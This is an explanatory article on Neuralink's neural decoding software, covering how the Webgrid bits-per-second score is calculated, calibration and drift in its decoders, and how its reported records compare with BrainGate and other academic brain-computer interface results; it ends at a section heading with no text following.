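# Neuralink's neural decoding software and its bits-per-second claims

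## How the Webgrid score is computed

Neuralink, an American company co-founded by Elon Musk in 2016, makes a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands for a computer or other device. Its users so far are clinical trial participants whose paralysis keeps them from using a mouse or touchscreen normally. The first, Noland Arbaugh, received the implant in January 2024 in Phoenix, Arizona. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh, who has quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury, had until then operated a tablet with a mouth-held stylus that a caregiver had to put in place. By January 2026 the trials had 21 participants worldwide, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

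Neuralink's N1 implant is wireless and carries 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. The threads sit in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement. Each electrode can pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. A spinal cord injury interrupts the path from the cortex to the muscles, but the cortex stays active, and its spikes still change with the direction in which a person tries to move a hand or imagines moving it. A trained model called a decoder maps this activity to an intended cursor velocity or click. Bliss Chapman, then an engineer at Neuralink, explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that the company's decoder is a deep neural network, and that the software around it passes the result to the computer as ordinary mouse and keyboard input. The network learns its mapping during calibration, when the user imagines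 movements on instruction.

Neuralink tests its decoding with a game called Webgrid and gives the score in bits per second. Its reported best rose from 4.6 in early 2024 to 11.32 in October 2026. Antipov (2026) relayed the latter figure in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* for the Russian site SecurityLab. A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four such options takes two bits, a choice among eight takes three, and a choice among N takes log₂ N. Someone who picks one cell from 1,024 every second therefore supplies ten bits per second. The score measures the information in the user's choices, not the amount of raw data the implant sends.

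### The game and where it comes from

Webgrid is a timed game played on a square grid of identical cells. The game highlights one cell, the player moves the cursor to it and clicks, and the game then highlights another. Clicking the wrong cell counts as an error. Anyone with a mouse can try it on Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, where the grid is now 35 by 35 cells and the player can turn on up to three types of click. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, on the fan site ElonX, describes an earlier public version with a 30 by 30 grid.

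The grid task predates Neuralink's version. Krishna Shenoy, a Stanford neuroscientist who also advised Neuralink, ran a laboratory that used such grids to test decoders in monkeys. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* (Kao and colleagues, 2015) used a 6-by-6 grid of squares, laid edge to edge to imitate a keyboard. The monkey had five seconds to reach the prompted square, but every other square could also be selected, so lingering on the wrong one counted as a wrong selection. The laboratory called the score for these tasks achieved bitrate. It goes back to a 2015 paper by Nuyujukian, Fan and colleagues, *A high-performance keyboard neural prosthesis enabled by task optimization*.

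Two years later, Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017) used the same task and score in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*. They tested three people with paralysis within BrainGate2, an academic clinical trial of implanted electrodes. The participants also typed, but typing speed depends on the phrase, the keyboard layout and how well the person knows it. Randomly prompted squares avoid these effects. Each square is equally likely and the last target doesn't help predict the next, so the number of bits has a clear meaning.

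Players select a target either by clicking, if the decoder recognises an intended click, or by dwell selection, which means holding the cursor on the target for a set time. Two of the three BrainGate2 participants could use either method, with a dwell time of one second, and clicking was typically faster.

### The formula

Pandarinath and colleagues give achieved bitrate in full. With N for the number of targets, C for correct selections, E for errors and t for the time in seconds, it comes to:

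B = log₂(N − 1) × max(C − E, 0) / t

The logarithm is the value of one selection in bits. The second factor is the net number of correct selections, which cannot fall below zero. If a target times out without a selection, C and E do not change, but t still includes the time spent on that target.

Both subtractions make sense if the cells are treated as keys on a keyboard. One key has to be the delete key, which adds no text, so only N − 1 keys can add to the message. A user who hits a wrong key must then hit delete to undo the mistake, so every error uses up one correct selection. Kao and colleagues point out that a user who is right half the time spends every correct selection on repairs and scores zero. Going faster helps only if the user stays fairly accurate. In the same amount of time, seventy selections with five errors among them score the same as sixty with none.

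Laboratories differ on whether to count the delete key among the possible selections. Kao and colleagues count it, valuing a selection on their 36-square board at log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits, while Pandarinath and colleagues exclude it and use log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits. On Neuralink's board of 1,225 cells, excluding the key changes the value of a selection by about a thousandth of a bit.

Neuralink's game page lists the inputs to the score (net correct targets per minute, grid size and the number of click types) but not the formula. The word "net" implies the same penalty for errors as in the Stanford formula, which uses all of these inputs when there is a single click type. According to ElonX, Chapman's record with a mouse is 17.1 bits per second on a 35 by 35 board. That board has 1,225 cells and log₂ 1,224 is 10.26, so 100 net selections in 60 seconds would give 10.26 × 100 / 60, or 17.1 bits per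 second. Others at the company were slower; Neuralink put its engineers' mouse scores at about 10 bits per second in 2024, which is about 58 net selections a minute on that board.

A score of 11.32 bits per second requires about 66 net selections a minute on the 35 by 35 board, or 69 on the 30 by 30 board, which is a little more than one per second.

If a target can require either a left or a right click, a correct selection identifies both the cell and the click type. The natural extension of the formula is to multiply the number of cells by the number of click types. Neuralink has not made public whether it does exactly this. If it does, each correct selection counts for more bits, and a user needs fewer selections to reach the same score.

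| Board | Bits per selection | Net selections a minute for 11.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 5.13 | 132 |
| 9 × 9 | 6.32 | 107 |
| 30 × 30 | 9.81 | 69 |
| 35 × 35 | 10.26 | 66 |
| 35 × 35, two click types | 11.26 | 60 |
| 35 × 35, three click types | 11.84 | 57 |

The record of 11.32 bits per second does not match any whole number of selections in a 60-second round on the 35 by 35 board, where 66 selections give 11.28 and 67 give 11.45. The 30 by 30 board does not produce 11.32 in 60 seconds either, nor does the larger board with two or three click types. The record round therefore probably ran for a different length of time or used other settings. The conversions in the table are accurate to within a few selections only if the round used the assumed board.

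### The same round under Wolpaw's formula

Achieved bitrate is one of several ways to put a number on information per second. The general name is information transfer rate, and the formula that brain-computer interface researchers most often mean by it comes from Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues, who worked with electrodes on the scalp in the 1990s. With N targets and a proportion P of selections correct, the information in one selection is:

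log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

The bit rate is bits per selection multiplied by selections per second, counting both correct and incorrect selections. The formula assumes that all targets are equally likely, that accuracy is the same for each, that a wrong selection is equally likely to land on any of the other N − 1 targets, and that one selection does not affect the next.

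In a 60-second round on a 1,225-cell grid with 50 correct selections and 5 wrong, achieved bitrate counts 45 net selections at 10.26 bits each, which gives 7.69 bits per second. In Wolpaw's formula, P is 50/55 and each selection carries 8.89 bits, so 55 selections in a minute give about 8.15 bits per second. The results differ by 6 per cent because the formulas treat errors differently. Wolpaw's formula measures how much an observer could learn about the intended targets from all the selections, including the wrong ones, and a good enough code could in principle recover all of that information. Achieved bitrate assumes that the user can correct errors only with a delete key. The two measures differ widely when accuracy is poor. At 50 per cent correct, Wolpaw's formula still gives 4.1 bits per selection on this grid, although a user relying on a delete key could not finish a sentence.

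That is why Pandarinath and colleagues consider bitrate the better guide to practical communication. The choice made little difference in their own data, because the participants made few errors and the two measures agreed to the first decimal place for all three. But those data do violate Wolpaw's assumption that errors are spread evenly over the board. Participant T6 clicked the correct square 92.6 per cent of the time and participant T5 97.7 per cent, and the misses fell mostly just outside the edge of the intended square. A near miss gives a lot of information about where the user was aiming, so Wolpaw's formula, too, undercounts. If the five errors in the example all landed on the four adjoining cells, with each cell equally likely, the round would carry about 8.8 bits per second.

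Neuralink's rule of counting net targets would yield 7.69, the lowest of these figures, so the company's formula is strict. The game's settings give more reason to question a high score than the formula does.

### How the settings move the score

Dwell time limits the Webgrid score. On a board of 36 targets with a one-second dwell, even a perfect decoder that put the cursor on each target instantly would need a second per selection, so no decoder could score above log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits per second. Kao and colleagues required a dwell of only 450 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds in which dwelling did not count, to allow for the monkey's reaction time. This raises the limit to just under 8 bits per second. On Neuralink's 35 by 35 board, a one-second dwell would cap the score at 10.26, so no one selecting that way could reach 11.32 with a single click type.

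Real scores can be closer to the maximum possible than they appear. Participant T7 in the BrainGate2 study could select a target only by keeping the cursor on it for a total of 1.5 seconds, and after each selection the cursor was held at the centre for another half second. At two seconds per selection, T7 could have scored at most 2.56 bits per second. T7 averaged 1.4, while T5, who could click, averaged 3.7. The selection rules explain some of that difference, but it is hard to tell how much because the two participants also differed in diagnosis and computer experience.

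Nuyujukian and colleagues varied the settings of two keyboard-like tasks performed by two monkeys and found that the achieved bitrate changed significantly. With the best settings, it reached 3.5 bits per second, then the highest communication rate on record for a brain-computer interface.

On a board of fixed size, adding cells increases the bits per selection but makes each cell smaller and slower to hit. Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, gives the time to reach a target as about a + b log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants for a given person and pointing device. Halving the width of every cell leaves the average distance between targets unchanged, so 2D/W doubles and each selection takes b seconds longer. It also quadruples the number of cells, which adds two bits to each selection. Because every selection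 includes the fixed time a regardless of cell size, the two extra bits take less time per bit than the earlier ones. A finer grid therefore raises the score, as long as Fitts's law holds and errors stay rare.

The BrainGate2 data support this, at least for one good user, T5, who averaged 3.7 bits per second on a 6 by 6 board and 4.16 on a 9 by 9 board. T5 made fewer net selections on the larger board, about 39 a minute compared with about 43, but each counted for 23 per cent more bits. Two of those rounds, from the same set on the same day, scored 4.01 on the 6 by 6 board and 4.36 on the 9 by 9 board.

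The advantage ends when the cursor wobbles by as much as the width of a cell. Past that point, the player has to wait for the cursor to settle or accept misses, each of which cancels out a correct selection. A person using a mouse can handle 1,225 cells without much trouble. With an implant, the highest-scoring grid size depends on how precisely the decoder can steer and stop the cursor.

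## How Neuralink turns brain signals into cursor movement

Most of what is public about Neuralink's software comes from Chapman, who described it at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024. Since then the company has reported one large change, a decoder built on 50,000 hours of recordings.

### From the electrode to the screen

The N1 implant detects spikes itself because Bluetooth could not carry the raw signal. Sampling 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second at ten bits a sample would produce about 205 million bits per second, but Bluetooth Low Energy carries at most two million. According to the investment firm Social Capital, the chip packs the detected spikes into small packets and sends them to a phone or computer.

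Bluetooth Low Energy allows at most one update every 7.5 milliseconds. With an early revision of the implant, updates could be 30 to 50 milliseconds apart, which made the cursor choppy no matter how good the decoder was. By 2024, the total delay from spike to cursor movement was about 22 milliseconds, according to Chapman. A neuron in the motor cortex takes about 75 milliseconds to affect the hand, so the cursor can respond before a hand would. Arbaugh told Chapman that the cursor seemed to move before he meant it to.

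On the computer, Neuralink's app converts the spikes into features, the numbers the decoder takes as input at each time step. In the motor cortex, the useful information is mainly how far a neuron's firing rate is from its resting rate. If a neuron fires ten times a second at rest and thirty times a second when the user imagines pushing right, the signal is the difference of twenty spikes per second. Chapman did not give the length of a time step or the exact features.

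He also did not name the type of deep neural network that Arbaugh was using, but he said that Neuralink had once used fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The company compared them with a version that first ran a sliding filter, or convolution, along each channel's signal. The convolutional version fitted recorded data better but was far harder to control in live use. Two decoders can have the same average error on a recording and still feel different to someone watching the cursor and reacting to it, so a good result on recorded data is weak evidence that a decoder will work well in live use.

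The decoded velocity then passes through settings that the user can change. Gain is how fast the cursor moves for a given decoded intention. Smoothing evens out jitter, at the price of some lag. Friction controls how easily the cursor stops and holds still. The bias setting cancels any movement the cursor makes when the user is imagining nothing. Leaving friction aside, a simple version of the arithmetic would be:

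cursor movement in one time step = gain × (smoothed velocity − bias) × length of the step

These settings can change a Webgrid score without any change to the decoder. High gain moves the cursor between distant cells faster but also magnifies any wobble as it reaches the target. Chapman sets the gain very high when playing with a mouse, so that small finger movements carry the cursor across the board.

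### Why a click is harder than a velocity

Errors in the decoded velocity partly cancel because the cursor's position is the sum of many small steps, and a step too far left offsets one too far right. The distance covered grows with the number of steps, but if the errors are independent, the accumulated error grows only with the square root of that number. After 25 steps, the error as a share of the distance is a fifth of what it was after one step. The user also watches the cursor and corrects its course.

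A click takes effect at once, and a false one can close a tab or send a half-written message. Suppose a decoder checks for a click fifty times a second and wrongly detects one in every thousand checks. Its specificity would be 99.9 per cent, but it would still produce three false clicks a minute. On a 35 by 35 Webgrid board, three wrong selections a minute would lower the score by about half a bit per second.

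The software could collect more evidence before clicking, but that would slow selection. At the record pace, each selection takes about 0.9 seconds, and a half-second wait would use up more than half of that.

Clicking and moving also interfere with each other. People hold the cursor still when they are about to click, so clicks in the training data nearly always come with low speed. Chapman recalled that in Arbaugh's first week with the system, the click signal collapsed whenever the cursor moved and rose again when it stopped. Arbaugh could not drag an object because the signal holding the button down vanished as soon as the drag began. A plain Webgrid round would hardly expose this fault, since the player stops on each cell before clicking.

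### Calibration, step by step

Neuralink begins with body mapping, in which the user imagines moving parts of the body and engineers check which movements change the recorded activity. The electrodes sit near only a small sample of neurons, so some movements produce much clearer signals than others. Arbaugh's imagined movements of his right thumb, index finger and little finger gave clear signals, while those of his left ring and middle fingers were hard to tell apart. The map only suggests which movements to try for steering the cursor. Arbaugh tried imagined movements of the wrist, the whole arm and the feet, and later found that he could stop imagining his body and simply intend the cursor to move.

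The next step is open-loop calibration, during which the user can't yet control the cursor. The app shows a cursor and asks the user to imagine pushing it right, left, up or down. In one variant, the cursor moves at a set speed and the user imagines driving it. In another, it disappears and the user imagines moving it 200 pixels to the right, onto a target. The app pairs the neural activity with the instruction to make the training data. Chapman compared this to trying to match a moving object with a numbed arm inside a closed box. Without feeling or seeing the arm, anyone would be inaccurate, and probably inconsistent from one trial to the next.

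Once the first model gives the user some control, closed-loop calibration can improve the model. The user steers a real cursor, and the software retrains the decoder on the new recordings. Webgrid suits this well because the highlighted cell shows where the user is trying to go and people will play it for hours. Arbaugh selected more than 89,000 targets in the first months, some in sessions from two to six in the morning.

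Closed-loop training can teach the model a user's temporary workarounds. A user who finds that the cursor works better when they imagine their hand at a certain angle will adopt that angle, and the next model will be trained on it. By the next day, the user may have forgotten the trick. Chapman therefore leaned towards open-loop methods, which are easier to debug and, in his view, contain the same information.

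Calibration doesn't have to take long. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its second participant, Alex, was moving a cursor less than five minutes after first connecting the implant to a computer. Social Capital puts a calibration at about 20 minutes, and Arbaugh could run one alone in the middle of the night. Research sessions sometimes lasted eight hours, and the team could try hundreds of models in a day, so the best score from such a day is selected from many attempts with many decoders.

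### The labelling problem

Each label given to the network represents what the user intended at a given instant, which nobody can observe. The app has only the instruction it gave and, in closed-loop use, the position of the highlighted cell, so any finer detail in the label is a guess. When the user tries to follow a cursor crossing the screen at constant speed, the software can label the intended speed as constant, or as higher at the start and lower at the end. If the user does ease off near the end but the labels show constant speed, the decoder learns to read easing off as full speed. It will then tend to overshoot, and on a board with 1,225 cells even a small overshoot misses the target.

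The existing decoder's output cannot serve as the label either, because it shows where the cursor went, which may differ from where the user was trying to send it. Training on it would train the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes.

Neuralink's work with monkeys shows that missing measurements are only part of the problem. An able-bodied monkey with an implant can use a physical mouse, so the engineers can record exactly what its hand does. Yet Chapman reported that a decoder trained to reproduce the mouse's movement gave worse control than one trained on labels that assumed the monkey wanted to go straight to the target.

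Chapman called labelling the core challenge because Neuralink had already dealt with the problems that previously mattered most: first a slow radio, then the network architecture, then software that lagged and crashed. Arbaugh had reached 8.5 bits per second, and Chapman thought the remaining gap to the company's mouse users came mostly from the labels. He did not expect more electrodes to close it, and he thought data quality limited simple two-dimensional movement more than data quantity did. He acknowledged that he was guessing, since nobody had exceeded that score before.

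### Lost threads

In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, some of the implant's threads retracted from the brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80 to 85 per cent of the electrodes failed, which would leave roughly 150 to 200 working. On the podcast, Musk gave a lower figure for working electrodes, 10 to 15 per cent.

The loss showed up quickly in the score. Neuralink's chart of Arbaugh's best result each day climbs from about 4 bits per second to about 8, drops to about 2, and then works its way back to a steady 8 or so. The company credits the recovery to three changes in software:

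- It made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the signals of neural populations. An electrode that no longer sits close to one neuron can still pick up the blended activity of many.
- It improved the methods that translate those signals into cursor movement.
- It improved the user interface.

Neuralink has not said how much each change contributed, and Arbaugh was also practising for hours a day. But the failed electrodes did not start working again. In August 2024, when Arbaugh's record was 8.5 bits per second, Musk said 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. A high Webgrid score is therefore poor evidence that the hardware is intact.

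Control depends only weakly on the number of electrodes. Chapman described the relationship as roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the channel count improves control by about the same amount. On such a curve, losing 85 per cent of the channels undoes the improvement from a little under three doublings, provided the engineers rebuild the decoder around the remaining channels.

During Alex's operation, the surgeons reduced brain motion and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink had seen no thread retraction by its first report on him, but only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were providing signals, so retraction can't be the only reason an electrode provides no signal.

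### Drift

Drift is slower and affects every user. The resting rates of the recorded neurons change from day to day, rather like a kitchen scale that no longer reads zero when empty. A simple linear decoder shows why the cursor then starts to creep. If rᵢ is the firing rate on channel i, bᵢ the resting rate at calibration and wᵢ the weight that the decoder gives the channel, the decoded velocity is:

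v = Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ)

If each resting rate later shifts by δᵢ, the formula gains a constant term, Σ wᵢ δᵢ, which makes the cursor drift in one direction even when the user isn't imagining any movement. Neuralink's network is more complicated than this formula, but Chapman named the shifting baseline as the main cause of the bias users notice. They can correct it by flicking the cursor to the side of the screen, which opens a window for adjusting the bias. The idea came from BrainGate researchers.

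Subtracting a constant doesn't correct other changes, such as a neuron that stops firing or starts responding to a different movement. As these changes accumulate, the decoder gets worse, and eventually the user has to recalibrate. Chapman said that how often Arbaugh recalibrated in 2024 depended on how well he wanted the decoder to perform.

In monkeys, Neuralink corrected well for shifts in channel activity. The software measured each channel's average activity while the animal played a game with a joystick, then subtracted that average during brain control. This worked poorly with Arbaugh. Chapman didn't know why, but suspected that a person's state of mind varies more between calibration and use. Arbaugh might be chatting or listening to a podcast during calibration and concentrating during use. Chapman also expected more electrodes to help, because random shifts on many channels would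 tend to cancel out.

### Pretraining on 50,000 hours of recordings

In October 2026 Neuralink reported a more general remedy. Its participants had by then produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of which couldn't be used for ordinary calibration because they had no labels. The company used the recordings to pretrain encoders, networks that convert the noisy, shifting spike data into a more stable representation. A decoder then uses that representation instead of the spikes themselves.

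The training was self-supervised, meaning that the training tasks were made from the data itself. A typical task is to hide part of a recording and have the network predict it from the rest. To do this well over months of data, a network has to learn patterns across many channels that persist while individual channels change. Antipov describes the model as learning from thousands of hours of each participant's own recordings. This is consistent with the 50,000-hour total, which averages about 2,400 hours for each of the 21 participants as of January 2026.

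*50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026), an article for the Polish site CHIP, gives the fullest figures. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on calibration, mostly in daily sessions of about ten minutes. With the pretrained encoders, some needed only about ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier.

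The 20-month result is striking but hard to interpret, because Łysoń does not report whether the encoder trained on recordings from the whole period. If it did, it could learn to line up the later signals with the earlier ones, which is easier than coping with changes that come after training. The figures for calibration time apply only to "some" participants, with no count given. The 11.32 record came in the same announcement, but the news reports do not compare the same user's results with and without pretraining, so it is unclear how much pretraining contributed to the record.

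Academic work supports the general approach. In *NeuroLens*, Zhang (2026) trained a self-supervised model on long-term recordings from mice and humans. Its encoder maps changing sets of neurons into a common representation, and a second component learns to predict how that representation will change. When trained on several days of data, the model gave more stable decoding over time than the best existing methods, including on later sessions. However, it decoded decisions and semantic task variables, which is a different task from controlling a cursor.

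Neuralink's models trained on several participants together have not yet improved live control, according to Łysoń. Pooling data is difficult because channel 345 in one brain lies next to a different neuron from channel 345 in another, so the network must learn what each channel means for each person. Neuralink still plans to reduce calibration to a single step or none at all, and to build a shared programming interface for the motor cortex, according to Jin (2026) in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*.

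The closest academic precedent did pool data from its subjects. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) presents NDT3, the third Neural Data Transformer, which was trained on 2,000 hours of spiking activity from more than 30 monkeys and humans. NDT3 is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each item in a sequence from those before it. Unlike most of Neuralink's recordings, its training data came paired with measurements of behaviour, such as movement and muscle activity. However, Neuralink has, on average, more than 2,000 hours of recordings from each participant.

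After further training on each new task, NDT3 improved decoding on eight datasets, and the gains held under several kinds of change in the neural signals. NDT3 could beat a model trained from scratch when the new task had less than about 90 minutes of data, but the two were about equal when it had more. Ye and colleagues had to enlarge the model to 350 million parameters to keep performance from levelling off at 2,000 hours of training data.

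Pooling hasn't helped Neuralink's users, even though ten minutes of calibration is well inside the range where NDT3 had an advantage. This may be because the two groups measure success differently. NDT3's gains are on recorded datasets, and Neuralink learned from its experiment with convolutions that a gain on recorded data can disappear when a person takes control of the cursor.

### Magnetic targets and the jumping cursor

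Neuralink's software also uses what is on the screen to guide the cursor. It locates small targets, such as the cross that closes a browser tab. When the cursor moves near one in a way that suggests the user wants to select it, the software enlarges the target's active area and the cursor snaps onto it. Chapman compared these magnetic targets to a phone keyboard that invisibly enlarges the letter most likely to come next. A related feature attaches the cursor to a scroll bar, so the same imagined push scrolls the page.

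With the jumping cursor of October 2026, the system tries to identify the intended target from brain activity and moves the cursor there immediately. This saves time but gives up the main advantage of decoding velocity, which is that errors average out as the cursor moves. The user has to notice a wrong jump and correct it before clicking.

It is unclear whether either feature is active in scored Webgrid rounds. Chapman explained both magnetic targets and Webgrid but did not say whether they are used together. Łysoń, Antipov and Jin all report the jumping cursor and the record without connecting the two.

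The effect on the score would depend on what information the software uses. Webgrid's cells fill the board, so one cell can grow only by shrinking its neighbours, and magnetism that treated all cells alike would do little more than steady the cursor. A jump based only on brain activity would be a legitimate way to score, because the user would still be choosing among the 1,225 cells. But if the software used the location of the highlighted cell, the formula would count bits supplied by the computer as the user's.

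## How Neuralink's records compare with BrainGate and other results

Neuralink's best Webgrid score has risen to about two and a half times its early 2024 level, with most of the increase in the first months. Arbaugh improved from 4.6 bits per second to 8.5 by August 2024, and the best score rose by another third over the next 26 months. Neuralink published the first two scores in the table below in May 2024. Chapman gave the third on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tesla North reported the fourth, and the last two come from Łysoń.

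| Reported | Participant | Score | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Noland Arbaugh | 4.6 | First research session |
| May 2024 | Noland Arbaugh | 8.0 | Best of a day, after threads had retracted |
| August 2024 | Noland Arbaugh | 8.5 | 10 to 15 per cent of electrodes working |
| January 2026 | Nick | Over 10 | Within the first week of use |
| October 2026 | Not named | 10.39 | Company record before the October announcement |
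| October 2026 | P15 | 11.32 | Announced with the pretrained encoders |

None of these reports gives the board size, round length or selection method used for any score. On the podcast, Chapman described a 35 by 35 board and a one-minute round, so a 35 by 35 board is the best guess for converting the scores into selections.

Other participants improved along with P15. According to the October announcement, six participants set personal bests, and three people passed the old record of 10.39 bits per second.

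### The academic scores

Neuralink had to beat the score of T5, one of the three BrainGate2 participants whom Pandarinath and colleagues tested. T5 was a 63-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and two 96-electrode arrays in the arm area of the motor cortex. He averaged 3.7 bits per second over 29 two-minute rounds on the 6 by 6 board, and 4.16 over eight two-minute rounds on the 9 by 9 board. The other two participants had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. T6 averaged 2.2 bits per second and T7 averaged 1.4.

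T6 could still move her fingers, so real movement might have been helping her. The researchers had her repeat the test while suppressing movement as well as she could, and she again averaged 2.2 bits per second. In an earlier BrainGate study she had managed 0.93. That study measured free typing, which takes more thought, but Pandarinath and colleagues estimate that the extra thinking accounts for only about 30 per cent of performance, so most of the gain came from the better system.

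Eight years later, *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) still used T5's 4.16 bits per second as the published score for comparison. Its participant, T15, is a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted them to decode attempted speech, and the team tested whether they could also steer a cursor. T15 hit his first target 40 seconds into his first attempt.

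T15 selected only by clicking in the scored rounds, which lasted three minutes each. He averaged 1.67 bits per second over eight rounds on a 6 by 6 board. The team then switched to a 14 by 14 board and changed the speed setting so that slow movements became slower relative to fast ones, which made it easier to stop on a small cell. Over the next nine rounds he averaged 2.90 bits per second, with a best of 3.16. His net selections rose from about 20 to about 23 per minute, even though the cells were less than half as wide. The larger board alone can't explain that increase, so the speed setting or practice must have helped too.

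*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that T15 went on to use the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated at an average of 56 words per minute by attempting to speak, kept a full-time job, and used the cursor for about two hours a day. The paper gives the same cursor score of 2.90, but no bits-per-second figure for daily use, because T15's only structured cursor tasks at home were for calibration. Total cursor calibration fell from 16.9 minutes a day to 9.2 when the team replaced a linear decoder with a recurrent neural network. Neuralink's participants spent about as long on calibration before the company introduced the pretrained encoders.

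A participant with another implant, whose electrodes rest on the surface of the brain, nearly matched T5's result. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* reports that the participant reached 4.15 bits per second on a version of Webgrid with 255 targets, on the ninth day of a 12-day experiment. The same person's best on a task with eight targets was 1.13 bits per second.

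| User | Electrodes | Board | Score | Net selections a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T7 | 192 | 6 × 6 | 1.4 (average) | 16 |
| T6 | 96 | 6 × 6 | 2.2 (average) | 26 |
| T5 | 192 | 6 × 6 | 3.7 (average) | 43 |
| T5 | 192 | 9 × 9 | 4.16 (average) | 39 |
| T15 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 1.67 (average) | 20 |
| T15 | 256 | 14 × 14 | 2.90 (average) | 23 |
| Arbaugh | About 100 to 150 working | 35 × 35 (assumed) | 8.5 (best) | 50 |
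| P15 | Not reported | 35 × 35 (assumed) | 11.32 (best) | 66 |

P15's score is 2.7 times T5's best average. If the assumed board is right, each of P15's selections carries 1.6 times as many bits as T5's, and P15 makes 1.7 times as many selections per second.

### Does the lead survive a fair comparison?

Neuralink called Arbaugh's 4.6 bits per second a new world record for cursor control with a brain-computer interface. Chapman put the earlier record at 4.2 to 4.6, depending on the paper and how one reads it. The lower figure fits T5's average of 4.16 on the 9 by 9 board. If the higher figure is right, Arbaugh only equalled the record in his first session. In its report on its second participant, Neuralink later credited Arbaugh with more than doubling the earlier record. That claim also depends on which figure is used, because his 8.5 is 2.04 times 4.16 but only 1.85 times 4.6.

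Some differences between the tests don't favour Neuralink. The N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes and T5 had 192, but only about 100 to 150 of Arbaugh's were working when he scored 8.5 bits per second, so electrode count can't explain his lead. Having more electrodes may have helped later participants, but no one can tell until Neuralink counts how many of theirs were working.

The wireless link also seems to matter little. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* describes two BrainGate participants who replaced the cables of their 192-electrode systems with wireless transmitters and achieved equivalent bit rates. The delays are similar too. BrainGate2's neural data arrived within 5 milliseconds, the decoder worked in steps of 15, and the screen took about 13 more, for a total of roughly 33 milliseconds, compared with Neuralink's 22. That difference is small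 next to the 900 milliseconds a selection takes even at the record pace.

Differences in practice don't consistently favor either side. T5 had been through nine sessions in about a month before his tests, and T6 and T7 had a year and a half of experience, whereas Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second in his first session. By the time he reached 8.0, Arbaugh had the advantage, having used the implant for 69 hours in a single week, while T5's scored grid rounds lasted 74 minutes in total. But Nick passed 10 within a week, so long practice isn't necessary for a high score, at least with the decoders Neuralink had by then.

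The selection method made little difference to T5, who could either click or dwell for a second. He clicked 2,379 times in 58 minutes on the 6 by 6 board, or 41 times a minute, so he can't have dwelled very often. The UC Davis rules were stricter in one respect, because the software ignored further clicks for a second after each click. On a 35 by 35 board with one click type, that would cap the score at 10.26 bits per second, just as a one-second dwell would. T15 took more than two seconds per selection, so the rule hardly slowed him, but P15 could not have set the record under it.

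Three other differences favour Neuralink, and two of them are large enough to need an estimate.

The first is the size of the board. T5 took about 1.39 seconds per net selection on the 6 by 6 board and 1.52 on the 9 by 9. Under Fitts's law, each halving of the cell width adds the same amount of time, which works out to about 0.23 seconds for T5. Going from a 9 by 9 board to a 35 by 35 one halves the width almost twice, so T5 would need about 1.97 seconds per selection and would score 5.2 bits per second. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that he could hold the cursor steady on cells about a quarter as wide as the smallest he was tested on. Even if the smaller cells took no longer to select, he would score only 6.7.

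The results also differ in which rounds they count. Neuralink plots each day's best score and announces the highest of those. Pandarinath and colleagues averaged every round, and their protocol didn't let them restart the initial calibration once scoring had begun. They recalibrated or corrected the cursor's bias before each set of rounds because they wanted to measure peak performance, but they couldn't discard a bad round.

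The spread of T5's scores suggests how far a best round can exceed the average. His rounds on the 9 by 9 board had a standard deviation of 0.39 bits per second. If his scores were normally distributed and he had played a hundred such rounds, his best would probably have been about 5.1 bits per second, or 24 per cent above his average. T15's best of nine rounds was 9 per cent above the average.

With both adjustments, T5's best score on Neuralink's board would be about 6.4 bits per second. That would beat Arbaugh's first-session score, so the claim that he set a record on day one depends heavily on the settings. It is still well below Arbaugh's 8.0 and little more than half of P15's 11.32.

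The third difference is the number of users. T5 was the best of three, and P15 is the best of a group that already had 21 members in January 2026. A larger group is more likely to include an exceptional user. But Neuralink's first participant had also passed the academic scores, and its second, Alex, beat the previous record for other companies' and laboratories' devices on his first day, according to Neuralink. Both did so before the trial had any other participants to choose from.

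Help from the interface is harder to estimate. The UC Davis software helped a little by ignoring clicks in the narrow gaps and margins, where 23 clicks fell over the 17 rounds. It also disabled the cell under the cursor for up to two seconds at the start of each trial, but as a result six of T15's clicks on the correct cell did not count. Neuralink's magnetic targets and jumping cursor could help far more. They would put the lead in doubt only if the software used information about which cell was highlighted, and there is no evidence that it did.

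### Other kinds of record

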